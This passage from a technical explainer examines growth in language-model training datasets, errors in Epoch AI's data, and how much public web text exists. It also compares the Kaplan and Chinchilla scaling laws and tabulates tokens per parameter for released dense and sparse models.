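| Entries since January 2020 with at least 10²³ FLOP of training compute | 65 | 2.9 times |
| Large language models, 2010 to 2024 (Villalobos and colleagues) | about 80 | 2.4 times |

The third row leaves out Google's PaLI, whose entry counts image-caption pairs. The row's threshold of 10²³ FLOP is the one Epoch AI uses for "large-scale" models. A fixed threshold makes growth look somewhat slower, because only the most expensive models passed it in 2020, while ordinary ones did by 2025. Even so, a rate of about three describes models near the frontier better than 3.7, which mixes them with academic experiments.

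Growth in computing power also suggests that training datasets are growing. Epoch AI's dashboard *Trends in AI* (2026) gives no growth rate for dataset size, but reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown five times per year since 2020. If developers followed the Chinchilla rule, tokens would grow with the square root of compute, or 2.2 times per year. Many have trained on more tokens than the rule advises, which would make the rate higher.

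### Errors in the data

Several entries in Epoch AI's database are wrong or use a different unit from neighboring entries. *Measuring dataset size in Machine Learning*, the database's counting guide, uses words rather than tokens because the number of tokens depends on the tokenizer. For English, Epoch AI multiplies the token count by 0.75, so GPT-3's 499 billion tokens became 374 billion words. Epoch AI aims only to get the order of magnitude right.

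The table does not apply the conversion from tokens to words consistently. PaLM's entry is 580 billion, which is 0.75 times the 780 billion tokens Google trained it on. Chinchilla appeared six days earlier, and its entry of 1.4 trillion is a count of tokens. The entries therefore make Chinchilla's dataset look 2.4 times as large as PaLM's, when the ratio in tokens is 1.8. The two Llama 2 entries have the same problem. The 70-billion-parameter model is listed at 2 trillion and the 7-billion-parameter model at 1.5 trillion, but the smaller model's training compute of 8.4 × 10²² FLOP corresponds to 2 trillion tokens.

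Others who use the data are also inconsistent about whether the unit is words or tokens. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026) gives the unit for language as words in the chart's description and as tokens in the notes. *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the investment firm BOND, shows the data as words growing 260 percent per year, while another BOND chart shows tokens growing 250 percent per year. These rates, equivalent to annual factors of 3.6 and 3.5, are close to Epoch AI's.

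Mixing words and tokens affects the growth rate less than it affects comparisons between two models. The factor of 0.75 between the units is an eighth of an order of magnitude, while the table spans ten orders of magnitude. In the worst case, every entry before July 2020 counts words and every later one counts tokens. Converting the early entries to tokens would then lower the growth rate from 3.7 to 3.5. For the 65 large models since 2020, which cover a shorter period, the worst case would lower it from 2.9 to 2.7.

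The entry for gpt-oss-120b, 150 trillion tokens, is probably a more serious error. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b on the same day, and its entry is 23 trillion. It would be odd to train one of two sister models on over six times as much text as the other. The larger figure also exceeds the median estimate by Villalobos and colleagues for all the text in Common Crawl, the largest public web archive, which is 130 trillion tokens before filtering.

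Epoch AI lists 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for gpt-oss-120b. Using the compute formula, dividing this by six and by 150 trillion tokens gives 5.4 billion active parameters, close to the 5.1 billion that OpenAI states. Epoch AI's staff probably estimated the compute first and calculated the token count from it. If so, any error in the compute estimate also affects the token count, which should not be treated as independent evidence about datasets.

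Replacing the 150 trillion with 23 trillion barely changes the fit, however, because one model among many has little effect on the fitted line, even at the end of the window. The rate for all 199 models stays at about 3.7, and the rate for the 65 large ones falls from 2.9 to 2.8. Combining this correction with the worst case for units gives about 2.6 for the large models.

Other entries are further off. Meta's XGLM-7.5B is listed with 1.7 billion tokens of data, but its listed compute implies training on about 490 billion, or almost 300 passes over the data. For translation, the counting guide gives the unit as words in one place and sentence pairs in another. One English–French collection has 348 million words or 36 million sentence pairs, a tenfold difference. Errors like these add scatter but don't consistently make the trend line steeper or shallower. Epoch AI allows for an error of a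 factor of three either way in its "confident" records, ten in its "likely" ones and about 30 in its "speculative" ones, which include GPT-4.

### From web crawl to training set

Most open datasets of web text start from Common Crawl, which holds over 250 billion pages. Developers use only a small part of it. They first extract the text a person would read. The whole page, with its HTML code and scripts, is 10 to 20 times as large. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the average page has 7,000 bytes of plain text, or about 1,750 tokens at four bytes per token.

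The second step is to remove duplicates, since the web contains many copies of the same news stories, licenses and product descriptions. Software can find exact copies by computing and comparing a short fingerprint for each page. Near-copies require a looser test, such as counting the short runs of words that two pages share.

The third step is to filter for quality. Simple rules discard pages that are very short, highly repetitive or in an unwanted language. Some developers then use a language model to score the remaining pages. One common score, perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts each next token. It tends to be very high for garbled text and very low for boilerplate.

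Villalobos and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Marion and colleagues in which ordinary filtering and deduplication left about 20 percent of the Common Crawl text. Marion and colleagues then pruned the remainder by several quality scores and trained models on what was left. The best model came from discarding half of the remainder, which left 10 percent of the original text. Villalobos and colleagues add that the discarded text seemed to offer no advantage over repeating the best 10 percent.

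Other teams have kept more of their text. Penedo and colleagues lost about 30 percent in the filtering step when they built the RefinedWeb dataset in 2023. They ended up with five trillion tokens, which trained better models than hand-picked collections of books and articles did. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that developers can use 10 to 40 percent of deduplicated web text without much loss of performance. However, the lower end comes from an experiment by Marion and colleagues in which 10 percent was a share of the crawl before deduplication. The same text was about half of the deduplicated text.

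Finally, developers mix the filtered web text with other sources, as OpenAI did when it gave Wikipedia extra weight in GPT-3's data. Giving curated sources extra weight does not always help, though. When Xie and colleagues tested different mixtures of the Pile, a public dataset of web text and curated sources, raising the share of web text to between 40 and 70 percent gave substantially better models.

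### How much public text there is

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the world has about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by people. A summary of their revised paper (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) gives a 90 percent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

They first estimated the raw text on the web that search engines index. Google's index has about 250 billion pages, with a 95 percent interval of 100 billion to 1,200 billion. At 7,000 bytes per page and four bytes per token, that comes to 440 trillion tokens. With a probability distribution for each input, they got a median of 510 trillion and an interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. The number of pages is by far the least certain input. Bytes per token matter less. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a 48-gigabyte sample that came to about 10 billion tokens, or 4.8 bytes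 each, a ratio that would make the stock a sixth smaller.

They then adjusted for quality by keeping 10 to 40 percent of the raw text, and for repetition by multiplying the result by three to five. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint of the first range is 20 percent, which leaves about 100 trillion tokens of distinct text. The midpoint of the second is just under four, which gives a total of about 400 trillion, as in the paper's charts. In the summary, the repetition factor is two to five instead, with a midpoint of about three, which brings the total close to 300 trillion.

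The estimate of 300 trillion is therefore a count of tokens processed, about two-thirds of which are repeats. Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens are 12 percent of that total but more than a third of the distinct text.

As a check, Villalobos and colleagues also estimated the amount of text online from the number of internet users. They estimated that people uploaded between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens in 2024, and added up such yearly amounts to get a total of 3,100 trillion. This total includes text behind logins on sites such as Facebook, so it is an upper bound on the indexed web.

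### When developers might use it all

Villalobos and colleagues forecast when a single training run would use the whole stock of text by giving equal weight to two projections. One extends the historical growth of 2.4 times per year from about 10 trillion tokens in 2024. The other starts from projected training compute and uses the Chinchilla rule to calculate the corresponding number of tokens. The combined forecast has a median date of 2028, with an 80 percent interval of 2026 to 2032. That run would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, over a thousand times the compute Meta used to train Llama 3 405B.

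Overtraining brings the date forward because it uses more tokens for the same compute. If developers use five times as many tokens per parameter as the Chinchilla rule, the date moves to 2027. At 100 times, it would have been 2025. Meta overtrained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 by a factor of about ten.

The projected date also depends on the growth rate. If training datasets grow 2.4 times per year from Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens in April 2025, they would reach a stock of 300 trillion tokens in the autumn of 2027. At 3.7 times per year, they would reach it at the end of 2026. Uncertainty about the size of the stock has a larger effect. At 2.4 times per year, a stock of 1,000 trillion tokens would last until early 2029.

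An earlier forecast, Epoch AI's *Will we run out of ML data?*, wrongly projected that developers would use up high-quality text by about 2024. It estimated the stock of such text at about 10 trillion tokens, assuming an even mix of web pages and curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens that year. Villalobos and colleagues traced the error to two findings. Carefully filtered web text could match curated sources, which raised their estimate fivefold, and models could train on the same text several times without much harm, which raised it by another factor of two to five. Better ways of filtering or reusing text could change the projected date again.

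The forecast covers only one kind of data, and developers could keep adding parameters to models after using all of it. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that enlarging models while the amount of text stayed fixed could improve them by as much as about a 100-fold increase in compute would, before it stopped helping.

### Repeated passes, private text and synthetic text

The factor of three to five for repetition is an assumption about training practice. Muennighoff and colleagues estimated in 2023 that repeated passes could multiply a dataset's effective size by three to 15. Villalobos and colleagues cut the top of that range to five because the higher figures would need very many passes, and they estimated that models typically train with one to four. The sparse models in Jha and colleagues' experiments began to get worse at four passes. Many recent models are sparse, and if the same threshold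 holds at full scale, the stock for them is nearer the low end of the estimate.

Private text would add more distinct tokens. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens, and that adding both to the public stock would delay its exhaustion by about a year and a half. They doubt that developers will use much of this text, because users never agreed to this use, the quality is probably low, and competing companies control the platforms. Developers could also hire people to write, but ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

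Language models can write far more cheaply than people can. According to a 2024 report cited by Villalobos and colleagues, OpenAI's models were producing 100 billion words per day. That is 36.5 trillion words a year, more than Qwen3's entire dataset of about 27 trillion words at the usual ratio of words to tokens. If developers could train on such output as effectively as on human writing, the stock of public text would no longer be a limit.

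The evidence that developers can use synthetic text to enlarge training datasets is mixed. When researchers train a model on another model's output and repeat this over several generations, the text becomes more uniform and less realistic. Mixing in human text reduces the problem. Synthetic text has worked best where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics, programming and games. Google DeepMind trained AlphaGeometry, which solves geometry problems, entirely on synthetic examples. Essays are much harder to check automatically, so success in mathematics may not carry over to ordinary prose.

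Stanford HAI reports that, as of 2026, some leading researchers believe developers have already exhausted high-quality human text, a situation they call "peak data". It finds no definitive evidence that synthetic text can make up for the shortage in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from most of its text. Mixing real and synthetic text can make training five to ten times faster, but the resulting models are no better than those trained on real text alone. Training on synthetic text alone has matched training on real text mainly in models much smaller than the leading ones.

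## How scaling laws divide compute between parameters and tokens

Developers usually know their compute budget in advance, because they know how many chips they have and for how long. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed, so doubling the parameters on a fixed budget halves the number of tokens. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to many smaller training runs, that predict which combination of N and D gives the best model.

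The best model here is the one with the lowest loss. For a language model, the loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of 13.5 percent for the right token, and a loss of 1.9 to 15 percent. With a fixed compute budget, a very large model has to stop training before it has learned much, and a very small one soon reaches the limit of what it can represent, so a model of intermediate size has the lowest loss.

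### Kaplan's law

In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the first widely used answer to how to divide compute between parameters and tokens. They trained Transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on up to 23 billion tokens of web text, usually for 250,000 updates of about 524,000 tokens each. With plenty of data, doubling the parameters reduced the loss by about 5 percent.

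"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) fitted the loss as a sum of two terms, one proportional to N^−0.077, where N is the number of parameters, and the other to S^−0.76, where S is the number of training updates. Doubling the updates cuts the second term by 41 percent, so a modest amount of training nearly eliminates it, and after that only a larger model helps much. The paper calculated that a developer should stop training when the loss is still about 10 percent above the level it would eventually reach, and use the saved compute to train a larger model. Compared with training to within 2 percent of that level, which the paper took as typical practice, this reaches the same loss with 2.7 times the parameters and 65 percent less compute.

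"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (Kaplan et al., 2020) gives the best split as N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27, where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and C is training compute. Under this law, a model trained with ten times the compute should have about 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the tokens. The paper concluded that "big models may be more important than big data."

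With the constants from Kaplan and colleagues, the best use of GPT-3's compute would have been about 310 billion parameters and 170 billion tokens. OpenAI used 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. The difference should have required little extra compute, since Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20 percent more. Other developers also trained on roughly 300 billion tokens as their models grew, with Megatron-Turing NLG reaching 530 billion parameters.

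Kaplan and colleagues knew that their law could not hold indefinitely. It had the loss falling as C^−0.05. But in separate runs on limited data, the loss had fallen as D^−0.095, so if tokens grow only as C^0.27, a shortage of data should eventually slow the improvement to about C^−0.03. The two curves cross near a trillion parameters and 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, a point they described as many orders of magnitude away. By the end of 2021, DeepMind had trained Gopher with two-thirds of that compute.

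### The Chinchilla experiments

DeepMind's researchers reopened the question in 2022. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split in three ways:

- **Training curves.** They trained each size of model for four different lengths of time. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they recorded which run had the lowest loss, then fitted a line through the winners.
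- **Fixed budgets.** They set nine budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and spent each one on models of many sizes. Loss plotted against size formed a valley, and they fitted a parabola to find its lowest point.
- **A loss formula.** They fitted one equation for the loss to all the runs and calculated its minimum.

| Method | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.27 |
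| Training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fixed budgets | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Loss formula | 0.46 | 0.54 |

Under all three methods, parameters and tokens grow at nearly the same rate. The fixed-budget method gave similar parameter exponents on two other datasets, 0.50 for web pages and 0.53 for computer code.

The first two methods give the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. When both exponents are 0.5, the ratio of tokens to parameters stays constant as compute grows. The training-curve method gives an optimal dataset of 20.2 billion tokens for a one-billion-parameter model and 21.2 trillion for a trillion-parameter model. Substituting D = 20N into the compute formula gives C = 120N², or N = √(C/120). For Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, that is 69 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. A dense model with a trillion parameters would be optimal only for a budget of about 1.3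 × 10²⁶ FLOP, over 200 times Gopher's.

### Minimizing the loss formula

Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for the loss is:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because nobody can fully predict the next word. The second term is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by limited training data. The fit gave E = 1.693, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.339 and β = 0.285. The best split of compute between parameters and tokens follows from these constants in four steps.

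1. A budget of C fixes the tokens at D = C/(6N). The loss then depends only on N: L = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β.
2. Raising N shrinks the second term and enlarges the third. At the minimum the two effects cancel, so the derivative is zero, which gives αA/N^α = βB/D^β.
3. Replacing D with C/(6N) again and collecting the powers of N gives N^(α+β) = (αA/βB) × (C/6)^β.
4. Taking the root gives N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). Dividing C/6 by N gives D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β)).

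The exponent for parameters is 0.285/0.624 = 0.46, and the exponent for tokens is 0.339/0.624 = 0.54. The token exponent β determines how fast parameters should grow because the two penalties must stay in a fixed proportion (step 2). The token penalty shrinks more slowly than the parameter penalty (β is smaller than α), so tokens have to grow faster than parameters to maintain that proportion.

The constants also determine the ratio of tokens to parameters. G is 1.30, so the optimal model for Gopher's compute budget would have 40 billion parameters and train on 2.4 trillion tokens. That is 59 tokens per parameter, about three times the Chinchilla rule. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that the formula predicted smaller optimal models than their other methods did, and attributed this to curvature in the data.

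### Errors in the published fit

The main cause was a faulty fit. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 245 of the data points from the positions and colors of the dots in a figure in the original paper. They set aside five outliers with extremely few tokens per parameter, refitted the formula to the rest and found two errors.

The smaller error came from rounding β to 0.28 in the published text, from the 0.2849 given in comments in the paper's source file. At 100 billion tokens, this makes the token penalty about 13 percent too large.

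The more serious mistake was in the fitting program, which averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up. This made the values so small that the program stopped before reaching the best constants, as one of the paper's lead authors later confirmed. The same mistake explains why Hoffmann and colleagues reported an 80 percent interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the parameter exponent. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval that narrow would take about 600,000 training runs.

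The refitted constants are E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. The exponents become 0.51 for parameters and 0.49 for tokens, and the ratio of tokens to parameters falls to about 20, so all three methods agree. The table compares the best splits of Gopher's budget with what DeepMind trained.

| Source of the split | Parameters (billion) | Tokens (billion) | Tokens per parameter |
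|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's law | 485 | 200 | 0.4 |
| Gopher, as trained | 280 | 300 | 1.1 |
| Loss formula, published constants | 40 | 2,400 | 59 |
| Loss formula, refitted constants | 72 | 1,330 | 18 |
| Training curves | 67 | 1,500 | 22 |
| Chinchilla, as trained | 70 | 1,400 | 20 |

The figure of 20 tokens per parameter is still imprecise. Besiroglu and colleagues found that for budgets of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, their fit is consistent with anything from 4 to 40. The best split is hard to locate because loss changes little around it. The next table uses the refitted formula to compare five ways of dividing Gopher's compute between parameters and tokens. The last column shows how much more compute each split would need to match the loss of the best one.

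| Parameters (billion) | Tokens (billion) | Tokens per parameter | Loss above E | Extra compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 5,310 | 294 | 0.177 | 92% |
| 36 | 2,660 | 74 | 0.162 | 18% |
| 72 | 1,330 | 18 | 0.157 | none |
| 144 | 660 | 4.6 | 0.162 | 19% |
| 289 | 330 | 1.1 | 0.177 | 94% |

A model half or twice the ideal size for its compute has a training loss only 0.005 higher, which is half the margin of error with which Besiroglu and colleagues could read a single data point. Developers can therefore depart a fair amount from 20 tokens per parameter with little effect on the loss. But at Gopher's ratio, almost half the compute is wasted.

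### Chinchilla against Gopher

DeepMind tested the prediction by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about as much compute as it had used for Gopher. Both models have 80 layers, but Chinchilla's width is 8,192, half of Gopher's 16,384.

| Test | Gopher, 280 billion (%) | Chinchilla, 70 billion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0 | 67.6 |
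| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4 | 65.1 |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 71.6 | 82.3 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 74.5 | 77.4 |
| Natural Questions, with 64 examples | 28.2 | 35.5 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 29.5 | 43.6 |

Chinchilla scored lower than Gopher on only four of the 57 MMLU subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic, and on four of the 62 BIG-bench tasks. It also outperformed the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG on LAMBADA and on three of four common-sense tests. A group of 73 forecasters expected in 2021 that the best MMLU score would reach 63.4 percent by June 2023, but Chinchilla passed that figure in March 2022.

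Chinchilla differed from Gopher in more than how it divided compute between parameters and tokens, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of that split. DeepMind also trained Chinchilla with a better optimizer and kept a more precise copy of its weights than it had for Gopher. In a trial with a 680-million-parameter model, these two changes alone clearly improved results. Chinchilla was also trained on over four times as much text, so its training data was more likely to include some of the test passages. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore gave more weight to tests where such leakage was less of a concern, including MMLU and BIG-bench.

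Hoffmann and colleagues also ran a smaller, better-controlled experiment. At 10²¹ FLOP, Kaplan's law gives an optimal size of 4.68 billion parameters, and the training-curve method gives 2.86 billion. They trained models close to both sizes, with the same ratio of depth to width, and the smaller one had the lower final loss. The evidence at full scale is much thinner because DeepMind had only two comparable runs.

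### Why the two laws disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run. Loss measured partway through, while the rate is still high, is higher than it would be if the run had been planned to end there. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule of about 131 billion tokens for every model and measured loss along the way, which overstated the loss of short runs. At small compute budgets this made large models look worse, because they could be trained only briefly. The best model size therefore appeared to start small and grow steeply with compute.

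Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found that the learning-rate schedule mattered little. They trained five tiny models, with 0.8 million to 4.6 million parameters, under several schedules. The parameter exponent was 0.46 with one decaying schedule per model, as in Kaplan's study, and 0.49 with a separate schedule for each of six training budgets, as in the Chinchilla study. Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation requires a difference in the opposite direction.

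The exponent that Kaplan and colleagues found depended on how they counted parameters. They left out the embedding tables because models of different depths then fell on a single trend line. In Pearce and Song's own experiment, the exponent was 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74, almost exactly Kaplan's figure, when they left out the embeddings from the same runs.

Omitting embedding parameters matters mainly for small models, and most of Kaplan's models were small, many with fewer than 100 million parameters. Pearce and Song estimate that a model with one million parameters outside its embeddings has about 4.7 million in them, and a model with ten million outside has about ten million in them. Between these two models, Kaplan's count rises tenfold while the true total rises only 3.5-fold.

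As a check, Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla loss formula to simulate 20 models across Kaplan's range of sizes, leaving out the embeddings. The exponent was 0.74 with the published constants and 0.78 with the refitted ones. The Chinchilla formula thus gives a result close to Kaplan's law when analyzed in Kaplan's way.

Larger experiments support this explanation but add two more causes. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* by Porian and colleagues used Kaplan's batch size, schedule and way of counting, and obtained a curve close to one of his, in which parameters grow as C^0.88. Pearce and Song list the causes that Porian and colleagues identified, in order of importance. The first was again leaving out the embeddings. The second was the warmup, an opening stage in which the learning rate rises from zero. Kaplan's warmup lasted about 1.6 billion tokens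 for every model, which was too long for small models and made them look less efficient than they were. The third was incomplete tuning of other training settings.

The two studies agree on the main cause, and the learning-rate explanation is now hard to defend as the main one, though it still appears in the literature. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), for example, attributes Kaplan's result to measurements taken early in training.

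### Later tests of the Chinchilla law

Other developers have found that parameters and tokens should grow at similar rates. Besiroglu and colleagues cite Google's work on PaLM 2 as a replication. They also cite a 2024 DeepSeek study that reached a similar result but found that the best ratio depends on the text, with fewer tokens per parameter for cleaner text. DeepMind's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter therefore depends partly on its dataset.

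The models used to fit the original scaling laws read less than one full pass of their training data, so the formula has no term for repeated text. Hoffmann and colleagues also found that the best model size grew more slowly at their largest compute budgets, which suggests that their law may overestimate the best size of very large models. All the models were dense, and sparse models need their own scaling laws.

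Work since 2025 has questioned the methods more than the main result. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) concluded that the original guidance holds up. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), on the difficulty of estimating scaling laws, cites work by Czech and colleagues on systematic biases in the parabolas used in the fixed-budget method. Such biases are plausible because, under the loss formula, the loss curve at a fixed budget resembles a parabola only near its lowest point.

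The Chinchilla formula, from Hoffmann and colleagues, adds separate penalties for limited parameters and limited tokens, so extra tokens help a small model as much as a large one. *Skaling* (2026) proposes an alternative that combines the Chinchilla exponents with a link between parameters and tokens similar to the one in Kaplan's work. On one collection of training runs, its error in predicting models larger than those it was fitted to was 0.47, compared with 1.48 for the Chinchilla formula. For the most distant predictions, which matter most to a developer planning a run far larger than any in the experiments, the errors were nearly equal, at 2.32 and 2.46.

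### The predicted growth of parameters and tokens

A scaling law divides growth in compute between parameters and tokens. Epoch AI reports that compute grows fivefold per year. If that continues, the published exponents imply that parameters will grow 5^0.46 = 2.1 times per year and tokens 5^0.54 = 2.4 times. The other laws divide this growth differently.

| Law | Parameters per year | Tokens per year | Parameters after four years | Tokens after four years |
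|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan (0.73 and 0.27) | 3.2 times | 1.5 times | 110 times | 5.7 times |
| Chinchilla formula, published (0.46 and 0.54) | 2.1 times | 2.4 times | 19 times | 32 times |
| Chinchilla formula, refitted (0.51 and 0.49) | 2.3 times | 2.2 times | 27 times | 23 times |

The error in the published Chinchilla fit changed the recommended ratio of tokens to parameters threefold, but it hardly changes the predicted growth per year. The choice between Kaplan's law and Chinchilla's affects predicted growth far more. If training compute grows fivefold a year for four years, Kaplan's law predicts 110 times the parameters and under six times the text, while both versions of the Chinchilla law predict that each grows by a factor of roughly 20 to 30.

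Text datasets for large models have grown 2.4 to 2.9 times per year, at or somewhat above the Chinchilla prediction. Parameters in the largest dense models have grown much more slowly than 2.1 times per year since 2022, partly because the Chinchilla law minimizes the cost of training without counting the cost of running the finished model.

Replacing Kaplan's law with the Chinchilla rule also cut the recommended parameter count at Gopher's compute budget sevenfold, from 485 billion to about 70 billion. If parameter counts then grew 2.2 times per year, they would take about two and a half years to return to 485 billion. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, lists this shift among the reasons that leading models shrank after GPT-4 and notes that it can happen only once.

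## Tokens per parameter in released language models

The Chinchilla rule is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, but the ratios of released models range from 0.5 to several thousand. The ratio is the number of tokens processed divided by the number of parameters, which for GPT-3 is 300 billion / 175 billion, or 1.7. The table below lists the ratio for 17 dense models.

| Model | Year | Tokens processed (billion) | Parameters (billion) | Tokens per parameter |
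|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 300 | 175 | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | 2021 | 300 | 178 | 1.7 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 2021 | 270 | 530 | 0.5 |
| Gopher | 2021 | 300 | 280 | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 1,400 | 70 | 20 |
| PaLM | 2022 | 780 | 540 | 1.4 |
| LLaMA-65B | 2023 | 1,400 | 65.2 | 21 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2023 | 2,000 | 70 | 29 |
| Qwen-72B | 2023 | 3,000 | 72 | 42 |
| Gemma 7B | 2024 | 6,000 | 7 | 857 |
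| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 15,000 | 8 | 1,875 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2024 | 15,000 | 70 | 214 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2024 | 8,000 | 9 | 889 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 15,600 | 405 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2024 | 18,000 | 72 | 250 |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 2025 | 14,000 | 32 | 438 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2025 | 6,000 | 7 | 857 |

Hoffmann and colleagues give the token counts for Chinchilla and the four models above it, and Epoch AI gives most of the later ones. Epoch AI lists dataset size, which can differ from the number of tokens processed. For LLaMA-65B, it lists 1.3 trillion tokens, but dividing the model's listed compute of 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP by 6 × 65.2 billion parameters gives 1.4 trillion. The count for OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, comes from *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026).

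The counts for Gemma, Google's family of small open models, come from *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026). Gemma 7B was trained on 857 tokens per parameter, 43 times the ratio the Chinchilla rule recommends. The paper incorrectly describes 857 as the multiple of the recommended ratio.

### From one to twenty to hundreds

Tokens per parameter had declined to around one. Epoch AI's compute figures imply that NVIDIA trained its 8.3-billion-parameter Megatron-LM of 2019 on about 180 billion tokens, or 22 per parameter. The same figures imply a ratio of 9 for Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG. Developers then made their models ten to thirty times larger while the number of tokens less than doubled, and the ratio fell to 1.7 for GPT-3 and 0.5 for Megatron-Turing NLG. PaLM's ratio is also low because Google published it six days after DeepMind published Chinchilla,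 too late to change the design.

In 2023 Meta released LLaMA-65B and Llama 2 70B with ratios of 21 and 29, close to the Chinchilla rule. The ratio has since risen well above 20, even among models of similar size. Alibaba's four 72-billion-parameter Qwen models had ratios of 42 in November 2023 and February 2024, 97 in June 2024 and 250 in September 2024. From Chinchilla to Qwen2.5-72B, the ratio for models of about 70 billion parameters rose 12.5-fold in two and a half years, a factor of about 2.7 per year. Nearly all of that increase came from more training tokens. LG AI Research raised the ratio of its 32-billion-parameter EXAONE model from about 200 to 438 in seven months.

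The largest dense models stayed much closer to 20. Llama 3.1 405B has 39 tokens per parameter. NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B, also from 2024, has about 26, if its listed compute of 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP is right.

A wider survey of 257 models whose developers had published parameter and token counts confirms that the ratio of tokens to parameters depends heavily on model size (Huang, Dwivedi et al., 2026, *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*).

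| Type of model | Median tokens per parameter |
|---|---|
| Dense, below 1 billion parameters | 6,800 |
| Dense, 1 to 10 billion | 1,040 |
| Dense, 10 to 100 billion | 210 |
| Sparse, per active parameter | 1,640 |

The median number of tokens per parameter falls 6.5-fold and then fivefold from one size class to the next. It would fall about tenfold each time if developers trained models of every size on the same amount of text. This suggests that larger models are trained on more text, but only up to about twice as much for ten times the parameters.

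### The same data, different sizes

Developers often train several sizes of a model on the same dataset, so the smaller models get more tokens per parameter. Meta trained Llama 2 on two trillion tokens, which is 29 per parameter for the 70-billion-parameter version and 286 for the 7-billion version. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports 1.8 trillion tokens for the 7-billion version, which would lower its ratio to 257. For Llama 3, the ratio is 39 at 405 billion parameters, 214 at 70 billion and 1,875 at 8 billion. The largest of these models has 51 times as many parameters as the smallest but was trained on only 4 percent more tokens.

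Training the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 took about 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion, or 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, more than DeepMind used for Gopher, a model 35 times the size. Under the Chinchilla rule, the same compute would have suited a model of about 77 billion parameters trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. Meta chose the small model because it is much cheaper to run.

A tokens-per-parameter ratio for "Llama 3" is therefore meaningless without the size of the model. Comparisons over time also need to account for size, because a list that moves from large models in 2021 to small ones in 2024 exaggerates the rise in the ratio.

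### Two ratios for sparse models

A sparse model has one ratio for total parameters and another for active parameters, and the two can differ more than thirtyfold.

| Model | Tokens (trillion) | Total parameters (billion) | Active parameters (billion) | Tokens per total parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.8 | 671 | 37 | 22 | 400 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 36 | 235 | 22 | 153 | 1,636 |
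| Kimi K2 | 15.5 | 1,040 | 32 | 15 | 484 |
| Trinity Nano | 10 | 6 | 1 | 1,667 | 10,000 |
| Trinity Mini | 10 | 26 | 3 | 385 | 3,333 |
| Trinity Large | 17 | 400 | 13 | 43 | 1,308 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 32 | 284 | 13 | 113 | 2,462 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 | 1,600 | 49 | 21 | 673 |

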